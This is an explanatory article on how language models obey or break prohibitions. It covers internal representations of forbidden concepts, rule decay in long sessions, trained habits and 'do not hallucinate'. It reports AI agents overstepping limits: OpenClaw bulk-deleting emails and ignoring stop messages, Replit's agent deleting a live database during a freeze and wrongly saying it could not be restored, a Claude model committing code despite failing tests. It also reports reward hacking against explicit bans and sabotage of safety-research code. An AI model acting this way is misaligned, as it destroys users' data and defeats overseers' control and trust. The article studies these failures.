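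In most of the measurements, scores were highest for requested concepts, somewhat lower for forbidden ones and far lower for absent ones. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore don't claim a full white bear effect, which would require forbidden concepts to score higher than requested ones. Forbidden concepts did score higher in one measurement, at the last token of the prompt in layer 3, where they averaged 0.667 and requested ones 0.366. But in the sample prompts, the ban ends with the concept's name, while the request ends with "in the description". The last token of the ban is therefore much closer to the name, which could produce the difference without any ironic process.

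They also tried bans that describe the concept instead of naming it, such as one on "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". In Llama, the concept's average score across layers was 0.553 under such a ban, compared with 0.138 when the concept was absent and 0.772 when it was requested by name. The scores fell in the same order in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. This shows that the probes detect more than a particular string of letters. It doesn't isolate the effect of forbidding, because the description itself also activates the concept.

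The evidence that forbidden ideas show up in the text is weaker. Ramnauth and Scassellati found a small shift in meaning. The text's similarity to the concept averaged 0.275 when the prompt didn't mention it, 0.284 when the prompt banned it and 0.395 when the prompt requested it. In matched comparisons, the ban raised similarity by 0.012 over prompts that didn't mention the concept. However, when the prompt banned something unrelated, such as flowers, the average was 0.299. Any ban seems to have moved the text slightly towards the concept, and banning the concept itself moved it less than banning something else.

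The reported rate of zero for forbidden names may be too low, because the researchers excluded outputs that named the forbidden concept from their analyses of bans. The zero is based on 375 outputs, while the other conditions have 408. If all 33 missing outputs were violations, the true rate was about 8%, not far below the 10% for prompts that never mentioned the concept. The exclusion also lowers the average similarity for banned concepts, so the comparisons of meaning are slightly biased.

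Some of what remains is hard to call leakage. When told not to mention self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. These topics are close in meaning to the banned one, but they may be what whoever wrote the ban would want to read.

### Aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey (2025) tested whether an instruction can change what a model represents while its output stays the same. Lindsey asked versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". To measure the word's presence, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity the word produces when a user asks about it, then checked how closely the activity during copying matched this pattern. Patterns for other, unrelated words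 provided the baseline.

Claude Opus 4.1 represented aquariums strongly when told to think about them and only slightly above the baseline when told not to. All nine production models in the comparison represented the word more strongly under "think" than under "don't think", but most still represented it above the baseline under "don't think". The gap between the two instructions was typically larger in the older, less capable models. It appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the final layers.

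The model generations differed most in the final layer. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above the baseline there, which Lindsey interprets as an impulse to say the word. In Opus 4.1, the representation had faded to the baseline by that layer, so the model could represent aquariums in its middle layers with almost no effect on the sentence it was copying.

Lindsey also replaced the instructions with remarks such as "I don't often think about aquariums" and "I often think about aquariums". The gap became much smaller or vanished, so the models were responding to the instruction and not just to a negation near the word. But because "think about X" is a request, the original gap shows only that forbidding a thought produces less activity than asking for it, not whether forbidding it differs from merely mentioning it.

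A 2026 replication on Google's Gemma 3 27B used the same 50 words and 50 sentences and added a prompt that never mentioned the word. As in the original study, telling the model to think about the word strengthened its representation, here from about layer 30 of 62 onwards. Under "don't think", the representation was barely stronger than under the prompt that never mentioned the word, and the difference was less than a tenth of the increase under "think". If mentioning a word doesn't weaken its representation, the ban can have backfired only very slightly, if at all.

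The replication also used a second model to describe Gemma's internal activity in words, and a third to score, from 0 to 100, how clearly each description referred to the forbidden or requested concept. The average score was 54.4 under "think", 1.2 under "don't think" and 0.04 when the prompt didn't mention the word. Under "don't think", the remaining traces were brief spikes at single tokens, and the highest score within an answer averaged 10.3, compared with 0.2 when the word wasn't mentioned.

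When told to think about a word, Gemma miscopied the sentence in 712 of 2,500 trials, mostly by adding that word. When told not to think about it, Gemma miscopied the sentence in only 4 trials, each time by removing the concept. For example, when the forbidden thought was "bread", it changed "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" to "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." The instruction concerned only Gemma's thoughts, but in these 4 trials the model also applied it to the text.

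### A comparison with bare mention

A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), best separates the effect of mentioning a concept from the effect of prohibiting it. Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that lists the words an internal state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across many contexts. As in Lindsey's experiment, they had Claude models copy an unrelated sentence. They compared four ways of bringing up a concept: asking the model to concentrate on it, mentioning it without any instruction, telling the model not to think about it, and calling it irrelevant to the task.

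The concept almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt didn't mention it. A bare mention made it appear on most trials, and asking the model to concentrate on it raised the rate only slightly. "Do not think about X" produced roughly the same rate as a bare mention, while calling the concept irrelevant made it appear well below that rate in every model. This pattern held when the concept was a member of a category, such as a fruit, and when it was the answer to a sum. A third task, silently counting the characters in a line, gave less consistent results.

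In the formula above, the effect of forbidding was about zero in this experiment, and nearly all of the persistence came from the mention. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the result to people who are told not to think about a white bear. It reports that a forbidden thought is much more active than one that was never mentioned, but it omits the comparison with a thought that was mentioned but not forbidden, so the ban seems to cause the activity.

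The forbidden concept appeared far more often in this study than in the Gemma replication. The two studies used different models, instruments and thresholds. Gurnee and colleagues counted a trial as positive if the concept ranked first at any layer and any token, so a single brief spike like those seen in Gemma could be enough.

Gurnee and colleagues also found something that looks a little like Wegner's monitor. They told a Claude model not to think about each of 40 concepts, and the concept usually surfaced anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in the lens on 93% of these trials and "damn" on 82%. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the rates were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word ever appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own lapse. But they have not shown that the lapse causes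 these words to appear, and an instruction that forbids something might evoke ideas of failure by itself.

These experiments support persistence but give little support to human-style rebound. A forbidden idea is usually more active than one that never came up, though in Gemma only slightly. No study here shows that forbidding an idea reliably makes it more active than mentioning it does. Rebound in Wegner's original sense is still untested, because it occurs after the ban ends and none of these experiments lifted the ban. A closer test would forbid a subject, later invite the model to write about it, and compare the result with that of a model invited to write about it from the start.

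### How an active idea can help a model obey

A model has to represent what a ban covers in order to avoid it, so even a perfectly obedient model would have some trace of the forbidden idea. One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that Claude uses this representation to avoid what is banned.

They wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it. One implied France by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They then asked the model to name either the country or a country that the sentence was not describing, and kept the 63 items on which it did both reliably. Finally, they removed the representation of the implied concept at different depths in the model and repeated the questions.

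Removing the concept of France from later layers, at 75% to 92% of the model's depth, made the model less likely to say "France" whether it was told to name France or a different country. Removing it from earlier layers, at 38% to 54% of the depth, had almost no effect when the model was told to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. Removing another concept of the same kind, such as a different country, had a much smaller effect, so the failures were not simply the result of damaging the model.

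The same idea can therefore help a model obey at one depth in the network and push it towards a violation at another. The experiment used short answers and only items the model had handled well, so it doesn't show that the same mechanism operates when a ban has to hold throughout a long text. It does show that the presence of a forbidden idea inside the model is a poor sign of disobedience. A developer who treated every trace of the idea as a violation would flag many obedient answers, and one who erased it too early in the network could cause the failures the ban was meant to prevent.

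## Bans on trained habits and on actions during long tasks

Rana's tests gave the model one chance to break each ban, because every answer was supposed to be a single word. Most bans last longer. A user's rule against em dashes applies to every sentence of every chat, and a rule against deleting data applies to every command a coding agent runs. Training may also have given the model a habit of doing what the ban forbids, or even rewarded it for doing so.

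### How small risks add up

If a model breaks a ban with probability p at each of n independent opportunities, the chance that it never breaks the ban is

P(no violation) = (1 − p)ⁿ

In the earlier example, a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 tokens left a 37% chance of no violation. To raise that chance to 99%, the failure rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one failure in 100,000. A developer can't easily tell these two rates apart by testing, because a model with the higher rate would still pass a test of 1,000 opportunities 37% of the time.

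The same multiplication applies to several rules at once. If a model follows each of ten rules in 95% of its answers, and the failures are independent, it follows all ten in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of them. If the failures are not independent, the rate could be anywhere from 50%, if no answer ever broke more than one rule, to 95%, if all ten rules always failed together.

Risks also vary from task to task. If half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a risk of 0.2% at each opportunity, the average is still 0.1%. But the chance of a clean record over 1,000 opportunities rises from 37% to 57%, because the violations are concentrated in the risky half. For word bans, semantic pressure is one source of this variation. Violations also depend on one another, because a model's earlier output becomes part of its input. One bulleted list makes the next more likely, so violations tend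 to come in runs, although the chance of the first violation is unchanged.

### Several rules at once

Real models can do worse than the simple calculation predicts. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on writing tasks with one to ten compatible rules, such as including or excluding a keyword, and checked the answers with a program. In one comparison, 57.4% of answers kept all the rules when the prompt had five, and 21.3% did when it had ten. If the rules were independent and equally hard, the first figure would mean that each rule was kept about 89.5% of the time, and 33% of answers would keep all ten. The actual figure is about a third lower, partly because adding rules also made the individual rules harder to keep, as Harada and colleagues found when they scored each rule separately.

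They also had GPT-4o judge the same answers. It marked 65.7% of the ten-rule answers as following every rule, about three times the true share. A developer who relies on a language model to check a long list of rules may therefore miss most of the failures.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several studies that used much longer lists. In one test, IFScale, models had to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them. Eliav varied the number of rules from 10 to 160 and found that almost every answer broke at least one rule once the list reached 80. This was true of all five models, regardless of the list's format or position in the prompt.

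Some rules are harder than others, which complicates these comparisons. Kutomanov's own experiment avoids this problem by using only one kind of rule. Each rule required GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so it both banned a word and supplied an alternative. From more than 640,000 replacements, Kutomanov estimated that the model could handle 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

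Even within that capacity, errors are common. If a text used each of 37 rules once, with an independent 5% chance of error each time, the chance of no errors would be 0.95³⁷, or 15%.

None of these results separates bans from requirements. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) does separate them, and it found that bans held up well. Mittal gave three models prompts that each contained a formatting rule and added a second task, such as an arithmetic problem, to see whether the extra work made the models drop the rule. Compliance fell most for rules about a particular point in the answer or about its structure. For a rule to end on an exact phrase, it fell by 17 percentage points in two of the models and by 50 in the third. Compliance with bans on particular words didn't fall in any model, and compliance with a ban on commas fell only in DeepSeek-V3.1, by 11 points.

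Mittal suggests that models keep obeying a ban because they can apply it at every new word, whereas they have to produce a closing phrase only once, long after reading the instruction. This seems to contradict the arithmetic above, in which every new word is another chance to fail, but both can be true if the risk at most words is close to zero, as it would be for a rare banned word that the task doesn't call for. The evidence is thin, however. Mittal tested each type of rule with only six prompts, run three times each, so a change of 11 points is about two answers out of 18.

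### Long conversations

Models follow rules less reliably as a conversation goes on, even when there is only one rule. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on rules that real users had given to chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns". The simulated conversations ran for 50 turns, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply. Between the first and last turns, average accuracy fell by 26% with one rule and by 38% with three rules given at the start. When the user introduced the three rules one at a time, it fell by 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule but 25% and 40% in the two tests with three.

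Replacing the rule with a new one brought accuracy back to its initial level, which suggests that the models had not simply become worse at following instructions as the conversation grew. But accuracy then fell faster than it had after the first rule.

Some of this decline could have occurred because the rule was no longer in the model's input. When a conversation became too long for a model to process, the software dropped the oldest messages, and in the single-rule test the rule was in the first message. This couldn't happen in another test by Canaverde and colleagues, because every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns. Average accuracy still fell by 27%, so models also break rules that are still in their input.

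A rule can also be hard for a model to find in its input. In MMMT-IF, a test that Kutomanov describes, users scattered up to six formatting rules through a conversation about images. Models followed a larger share of the rules, by an average of 22.3 percentage points, when all of them were repeated at the end of the input. Finding the rules was therefore part of the difficulty.

Canaverde and colleagues do not report bans separately. The main attempt to do so is Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*. As the title suggests, Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade during a long session while requirements last. In the experiment, an agent reads a file with eight formatting rules on turn 2, spends the following turns investigating a fault in a website, and finally has to write a detailed report on the incident, somewhere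 between turn 5 and turn 25. Gamage tested 12 models but recorded compliance with each rule for only four. Two of them gave these results at the shortest and longest sessions, in percent of reports that kept the rule:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 | Mistral Large 3, turn 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 | Qwen 3.5, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
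| End with "[AUDIT-OK]" | 100 | 100 | 47 | 33 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 53 | 100 | 93 |
| No headings | 100 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| No first person | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |
| Never use "however" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The paper's best-known result is that Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. That result covers only one rule in one model. Compliance with most of the other bans held up nearly as well as compliance with the requirements. Qwen 3.5 usually broke one of the requirements from the start, and Nemotron was also unreliable on some of them. Gemma 4 31B broke the bullet-point ban twice in 363 sessions and otherwise followed every rule.

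The strength of the habit a rule opposes explains this table better than whether the rule is a ban or a requirement. In Mistral, the bans on bulleted lists and code blocks decayed most. Models tend to use bulleted lists in technical reports, and these reports often need code blocks to show commands or logs. By contrast, a report on a website fault rarely needs the word "however".

Requirements have another advantage in a long session. Each time the model begins a reply with "STATUS:", it adds an example that it can copy on the next turn. Obeying a ban on bulleted lists adds no such example, but breaking it adds a list to copy. Gamage favours a different explanation, that the model attends less to the rules as text accumulates, but acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the two. Rewriting the earlier turns to remove violations would help separate them, because any remaining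 decline in compliance could not come from copying.

Gamage also argues that bans on revealing passwords or running untrusted code should decay in the same way, because they have the same form as a ban on bullet points. This remains untested. Developers train models to be careful with secrets, so the trained habit probably supports a ban on revealing passwords.

### Habits left over from training

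For a long time, ChatGPT's use of em dashes was the best-known habit that users could not forbid. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that if users banned em dashes in their custom instructions, which apply to all of their chats, ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that Altman called this a "small-but-happy win", and Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025) describes the ban as a longstanding instruction that the model had finally begun to follow.

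The announcement included no violation rates from before or after the change, so it isn't evidence that the ban now holds every time. It also concerned only obedience to the ban, not removal of the habit itself. Five months later, OpenAI was still discouraging em dashes in the Codex system prompt, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI Codex system prompt includes explicit directive to "never talk about goblins"* (2026).

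The goblins in the same prompt are better documented because OpenAI traced the habit to its source. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The reward that OpenAI had used to train this personality favoured answers with creatures in them. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company checked, the reward scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same problem without them.

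OpenAI had applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and the company then used model-written answers as examples for further training. Its search of these examples in GPT-5.5's training data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used as verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

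OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added a ban to the Codex prompt. The ban, which Willison quotes, names goblins, gremlins and the four newer creatures, and extends to all other animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The prompt, more than 3,500 words long, states the ban twice. The repetition may mean that stating it once did not work, or it may be the result of careless editing.

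Nobody has published figures on how well the ban worked. PC Gamer relays one user's report that goblins kept appearing after the update, but one report is not enough to judge the ban. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban, so anyone could measure its effect by running the same requests both ways and counting mentions of creatures.

### Bans on behaviour that training rewards

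The goblin reward was a mistake in scoring style. A harder case is reward hacking, in which a model can get a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the developer checks its work. In a coding task, for example, the model might satisfy the automatic checks without solving the problem. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so training will encourage such shortcuts whenever the checks fail to catch them.

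In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 and other recent models sometimes obtained impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting the scoring. METR added instructions not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, but o3 still often cheated. When METR asked the models about this kind of behaviour, they disavowed it and acknowledged that the user did not want it. A failure to understand the ban is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the model may not have applied this understanding while working on the task.

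Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) examines what happens when the ban is already present during training. The researchers gave a model documents about reward hacking and then trained it on coding tasks they knew it could exploit. Once the model had learned to exploit them, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging code meant for safety research.

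They then varied whether the training prompt forbade the shortcuts or called them acceptable. The model learned to take them in both cases, but most of the unrelated misbehaviour disappeared when the prompt allowed them. The researchers' explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to break rules in general, whereas cheating with permission does not.

The ban had so little effect because the reward did not measure whether the model obeyed it. Reinforcement learning raises P(y | x), the probability of a rewarded answer y given a prompt x. When x contains "do not cheat" and y is a successful cheat, training makes the model more likely to cheat in response to a prompt that forbids it. The instruction can make cheating rarer at first, which leaves fewer cheats to reward, but each cheat that scores well makes the instruction less effective.

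This differs from Gamage's experiment, where the habit of using bullet points came from training unrelated to the ban. A model rewarded for violating a ban during training has practiced ignoring the ban itself. A more emphatic ban might not help, since the model could learn to ignore that too.

### Rules about actions

An agent that breaks a rule about actions may delete something before anyone notices, whereas someone can correct text that breaks a rule about wording. Rules about actions are also harder to test, because an agent can comply by accident.

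*I Tested LLM Agents on Simple Safety Rules*, a 2025 pilot study, tested whether six small models could reach a green square on a 36-square grid while following one rule, such as never stepping on a red square or never picking up a blue key. The models were most likely to follow the only positively worded rule, which was to pick up a yellow ball before opening any door. This is weak evidence for positive wording, because many of the models couldn't handle objects at all, so they never got as far as opening a door and had no chance to break the rule. Similarly, Llama 4 Maverick broke rules more often than the weaker Llama 4 Scout, apparently because it was better at picking up the forbidden object.

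The rule also made the models reach the goal less often. In one layout with a simple detour around the red squares, their success rate was 80% without the rule and 14% with it. An agent under pressure to finish its task therefore has a reason to treat such a rule as an obstacle.

An agent may break a rule about actions because the rule was no longer in the text the model received. In that case, the model could not have followed it, and the fault lies in the software that manages the conversation. If the rule was still there, the model may have given it too little weight, misjudged what a command would do, or put the task first. Anyone with a complete record of the session could investigate by rerunning the model from just before the violation, with and without the rule. If the model chose the forbidden action equally often both ways, the rule had no effect. If it chose the action more often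 without the rule, the rule had some effect but not enough. The cause is much harder to establish from published accounts, as two well-known deletions show.

#### The OpenClaw deletions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The instruction, which Willison (2026) reprints, ended "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw began deleting emails in bulk. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer it was running on.

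Yue explained that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. Yue said the original instruction was lost in this step. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The small inbox presumably never triggered compaction, so those weeks of success were little evidence that the workflow was safe on a larger one.

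If the explanation is right, the rule failed because the compaction dropped it, leaving the agent with the request to clean up the inbox but not the condition on it. A summary is quite likely to omit a ban like this, because the emails and the progress so far fill most of the session, and the ban is only a few words near the beginning that have not yet had any effect.

The lost instruction doesn't explain everything. Yue's screenshot shows messages sent during the deletions, including "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", all within about two minutes, but the agent carried on. These messages were probably too recent to have been lost to compaction. The model may have received them and disregarded them, or the software may have held them back until the model had finished its current run. We can't tell which from the screenshot.

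A third possible cause of the original failure is that other standing instructions told the agent to be proactive. Someone suggested this to Yue, who had deleted all such instructions that could be found before the failure. Yue replied that one might have been left, and that this part was still unexplained. OpenClaw later acknowledged breaking the rule and said it had saved the rule as a permanent one. It also promised that "It won't happen again", as quoted by Windows Central. None of this shows what was in the model's context when it deleted the emails, since it wrote the apology later, in reply to a complaint.

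#### The Replit deletion

The other case began in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, spent several days building an app with Replit's AI agent. The agent deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Fortune (2025) reports, from Lemkin's posts, that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was not supposed to change anything.

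The published accounts agree on the deletion but are less clear about the instructions. SaaStr later wrote that the agent kept changing code during freezes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin also says he told the agent something eleven times in capitals, but his remark follows a description of the agent filling a database with invented people, so it may refer to that. Either way, the count is a poor measure of how often the agent broke a rule, because we don't know how often it obeyed.

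Distance from the instruction cannot explain every violation. On 20 July, two days after reporting the deletion, Lemkin wrote that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in such apps, then added that the agent had broken the freeze again within seconds of that post. Lemkin kept repeating the rule, so it is unlikely to have been missing from the session each time. No one has published the text that the model received when it made the deletion, so it is uncertain whether that text included the freeze.

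If the freeze was present, its ban on changes conflicted with almost everything the agent was built to do. At the time, Replit had no mode in which a user could discuss plans without giving the agent the ability to act, so every question went to a system designed to respond by changing the app. Apple's instruction to a model not to answer the questions in a message created a similar conflict, but a single lapse by Replit's agent could destroy data.

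The agent may also have misjudged what its command would do. SaaStr had assumed that the app had separate databases for development and for real customers, but it used one database for both, so a command that would have been harmless on test data erased live records. The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing, and both Fortune and SaaStr repeat this. But a model's account of its own past actions is also generated text and may be unreliable. The same agent insisted that the database could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

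In a third, much smaller case, the rule was more clearly present. A programmer commenting under *I Tested LLM Agents on Simple Safety Rules* had told two Claude models, in increasingly strong terms, never to commit code (save it to the project's permanent record) unless every test passed. One of them wrote that it was "down to only 22 failures from 84" and committed the code anyway. This is an anecdote, but because the model mentioned the failing tests just before committing, the case fits an overridden rule much better than a forgotten one. Keeping the instruction in view would not have been enough to prevent the commit.

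Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a planning-only mode. Neither change depended on the agent obeying instructions more reliably. With separate databases, an agent that ignored a freeze could still damage the test data, but by default it would have no access to the customers' records.

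## What a model must know to obey "do not hallucinate"

A model told "do not hallucinate" usually has to recognise falsehoods using only its own internal activity, because no barrier like Replit's separate databases can keep them out of its answers. People disagree about whether that internal activity contains the information the model needs.

### Goldberg's argument and the main objection

Yoav Goldberg, posting as yoavg in September 2024, at first found the instruction silly but later decided that a model could follow it under two conditions. The model must have an internal signal that it is hallucinating, which can influence its output, and it must associate the words "don't hallucinate" with that signal. Goldberg thought the first condition plausible because recalling a fact and improvising one are presumably different processes. If so, fine-tuning the model on contrasting examples would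 easily meet the second. Goldberg assumed that recent commercial models had probably been trained this way, but offered no evidence.

If a model can hallucinate less on request, it seems odd that its developers don't train it to do so all the time. Goldberg noticed this too, and guessed that constant caution might have an unwanted side effect. A likely one is that the model would also withhold many correct answers.

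A commenter under Goldberg's post objected that a language model only manipulates symbols, and that no rearrangement of symbols can reveal which possible world is the real one. The commenter is right that a model can't be certain which world is real. If everything a model had read gave the same wrong date for a battle, nothing inside the model would mark the date as wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that models reproduce errors from their training text.

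A model can hallucinate less without having access to the truth. It only needs a self-assessment signal that predicts whether its answer is correct better than chance. This signal could come from inside the model, because whether it has stored an answer is a fact about the model, and stored answers are more often true than improvised ones. Without access to the truth, the model can't obey perfectly, but how much it can reduce hallucination depends on how good the signal is and whether the model uses it.

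### Evidence of an internal signal

Goldberg cited two 2023 papers in which researchers read such signals from models' internal activity, one to detect false statements and the other to detect unanswerable questions. These results only partly support the first condition. A probe can show that the information is present, but the researchers train the probe themselves, and the model may never use that information.

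Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, went further by changing the signal. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into simpler patterns, and found patterns that indicate whether the model recognises the person or thing in a question. By adjusting these patterns, they could make a model refuse questions about familiar things, or invent details about unfamiliar things it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The patterns came from a model with no chat training, yet they also controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training had apparently connected "I don't know" to an existing mechanism, much as Goldberg's second condition requires.

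In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, a "can't answer" circuit is active by default, and a familiar name switches it off. The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact, because the name switches the circuit off anyway. This could explain an example from Kalai and colleagues, who asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles. Those chatbots used other companies' models, though, and may have failed for other reasons.

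The circuit's "I don't know" feature seems to reflect partly what the speaker in the text would know, as well as what the model knows. A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the feature becomes more active when the model plays a child, even though the model knows the answer.

Models may also have no single internal signal of truthfulness that an instruction could make them use. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues found that models' internal activity contains more information about their errors than earlier work had recognised, and that this information is concentrated at particular tokens. However, error detectors trained on one dataset failed on others, so they concluded that models encode truthfulness in several ways. A model trained to obey "do not hallucinate" when answering trivia questions might not obey it in other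 tasks, such as writing summaries or citing legal cases.

### When the signal does not decide the answer

Models sometimes give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models trivia questions six times each and counted a model as knowing an answer if it answered correctly every time. They then asked the known questions again with new prompts, some of which included a request for accuracy or a persona. The models got about 4% to 14% of these questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when asked for truthful and accurate answers. The request may not have caused the switch, because the new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three.

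To check that these errors differed from those caused by ignorance, Simhi and colleagues pushed the models' internal activity towards the pattern typical of correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on trivia questions whose answers the models knew, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions whose answers they didn't know.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions came with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. A model that abstained whenever its certainty was low would still make these errors. Instruction tuning seems to make the problem worse. In one version of Mistral, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5 before instruction tuning and at least 0.9 after it.

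A model can also detect that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. To study this, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared two scores in ten open models just before each wrote its first token. They subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer. A positive margin means the model favours answering.

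In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the model that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Other researchers found similarly late and insufficient corrections for negated questions.

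Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small separate classifier on the contributions of these parts. In 81% of cases, it decided correctly whether to answer, compared with 69% for the models themselves. The models therefore contained useful information that they did not use when deciding whether to answer. The study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones.

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, found a comparable gap in 12 leading models. The questions were about unpredictable events, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could answer with a probability, search the web or decline. They answered 6.5% of the bare questions but 54% of those that came with a full panel of market indicators. When Aggarwal asked them to judge first whether a question was knowable, they called 90% of the questions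 unknowable and then answered only 0.4% of those. The models could recognise unknowable questions, but they often didn't apply that judgement unless the prompt asked for it.

The 54% is less alarming than it looks because it includes answers such as "52% likely to rise", which imply almost no knowledge. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50%, the figure was 7.5%. The 54% is also an average over models that differed widely. Four never answered under any panel, and three answered regardless of the panel.

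Training can connect a signal to a model's answers, but the connection may not generalise. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In every model, probes could detect almost perfectly whether a negated statement was true, but several models used this information in their answers only after the training. The same kind of training made the models' answers worse, on average, when the task was to recognise text written by AI. Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts for that task to one model's training. The model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages improved, but its judgements of chat messages became reversed. Goldberg was probably right that fine-tuning can meet the second condition, but seems too optimistic in calling it "easy".

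### What the signal cannot supply

A perfect self-assessment signal could reveal that a model doesn't know someone's birthday, but it couldn't provide the birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how such gaps lead to errors after pretraining. They relate writing true statements to an apparently easier task, which is telling valid statements from false ones. In a test set, half of the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem is

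err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is its error rate on the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it rates above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. Pretraining tends to make δ small too. A model that misclassifies 10% of the test statements will therefore write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time.

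The factor of two comes from the two ways to fail the test. A model that accepts a false statement gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice the statement's weight in the test. A model that rejects a valid statement gives it too little probability. Since δ is small, the missing probability has to go to other statements the model also rates as unlikely, and nearly all of those are false.

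The inequality holds in only one direction, so a model that classifies well may still write many falsehoods. The test is also easier than obeying "do not hallucinate" because it uses random errors. A model's own errors are the ones it finds most plausible, so they are probably harder to catch.

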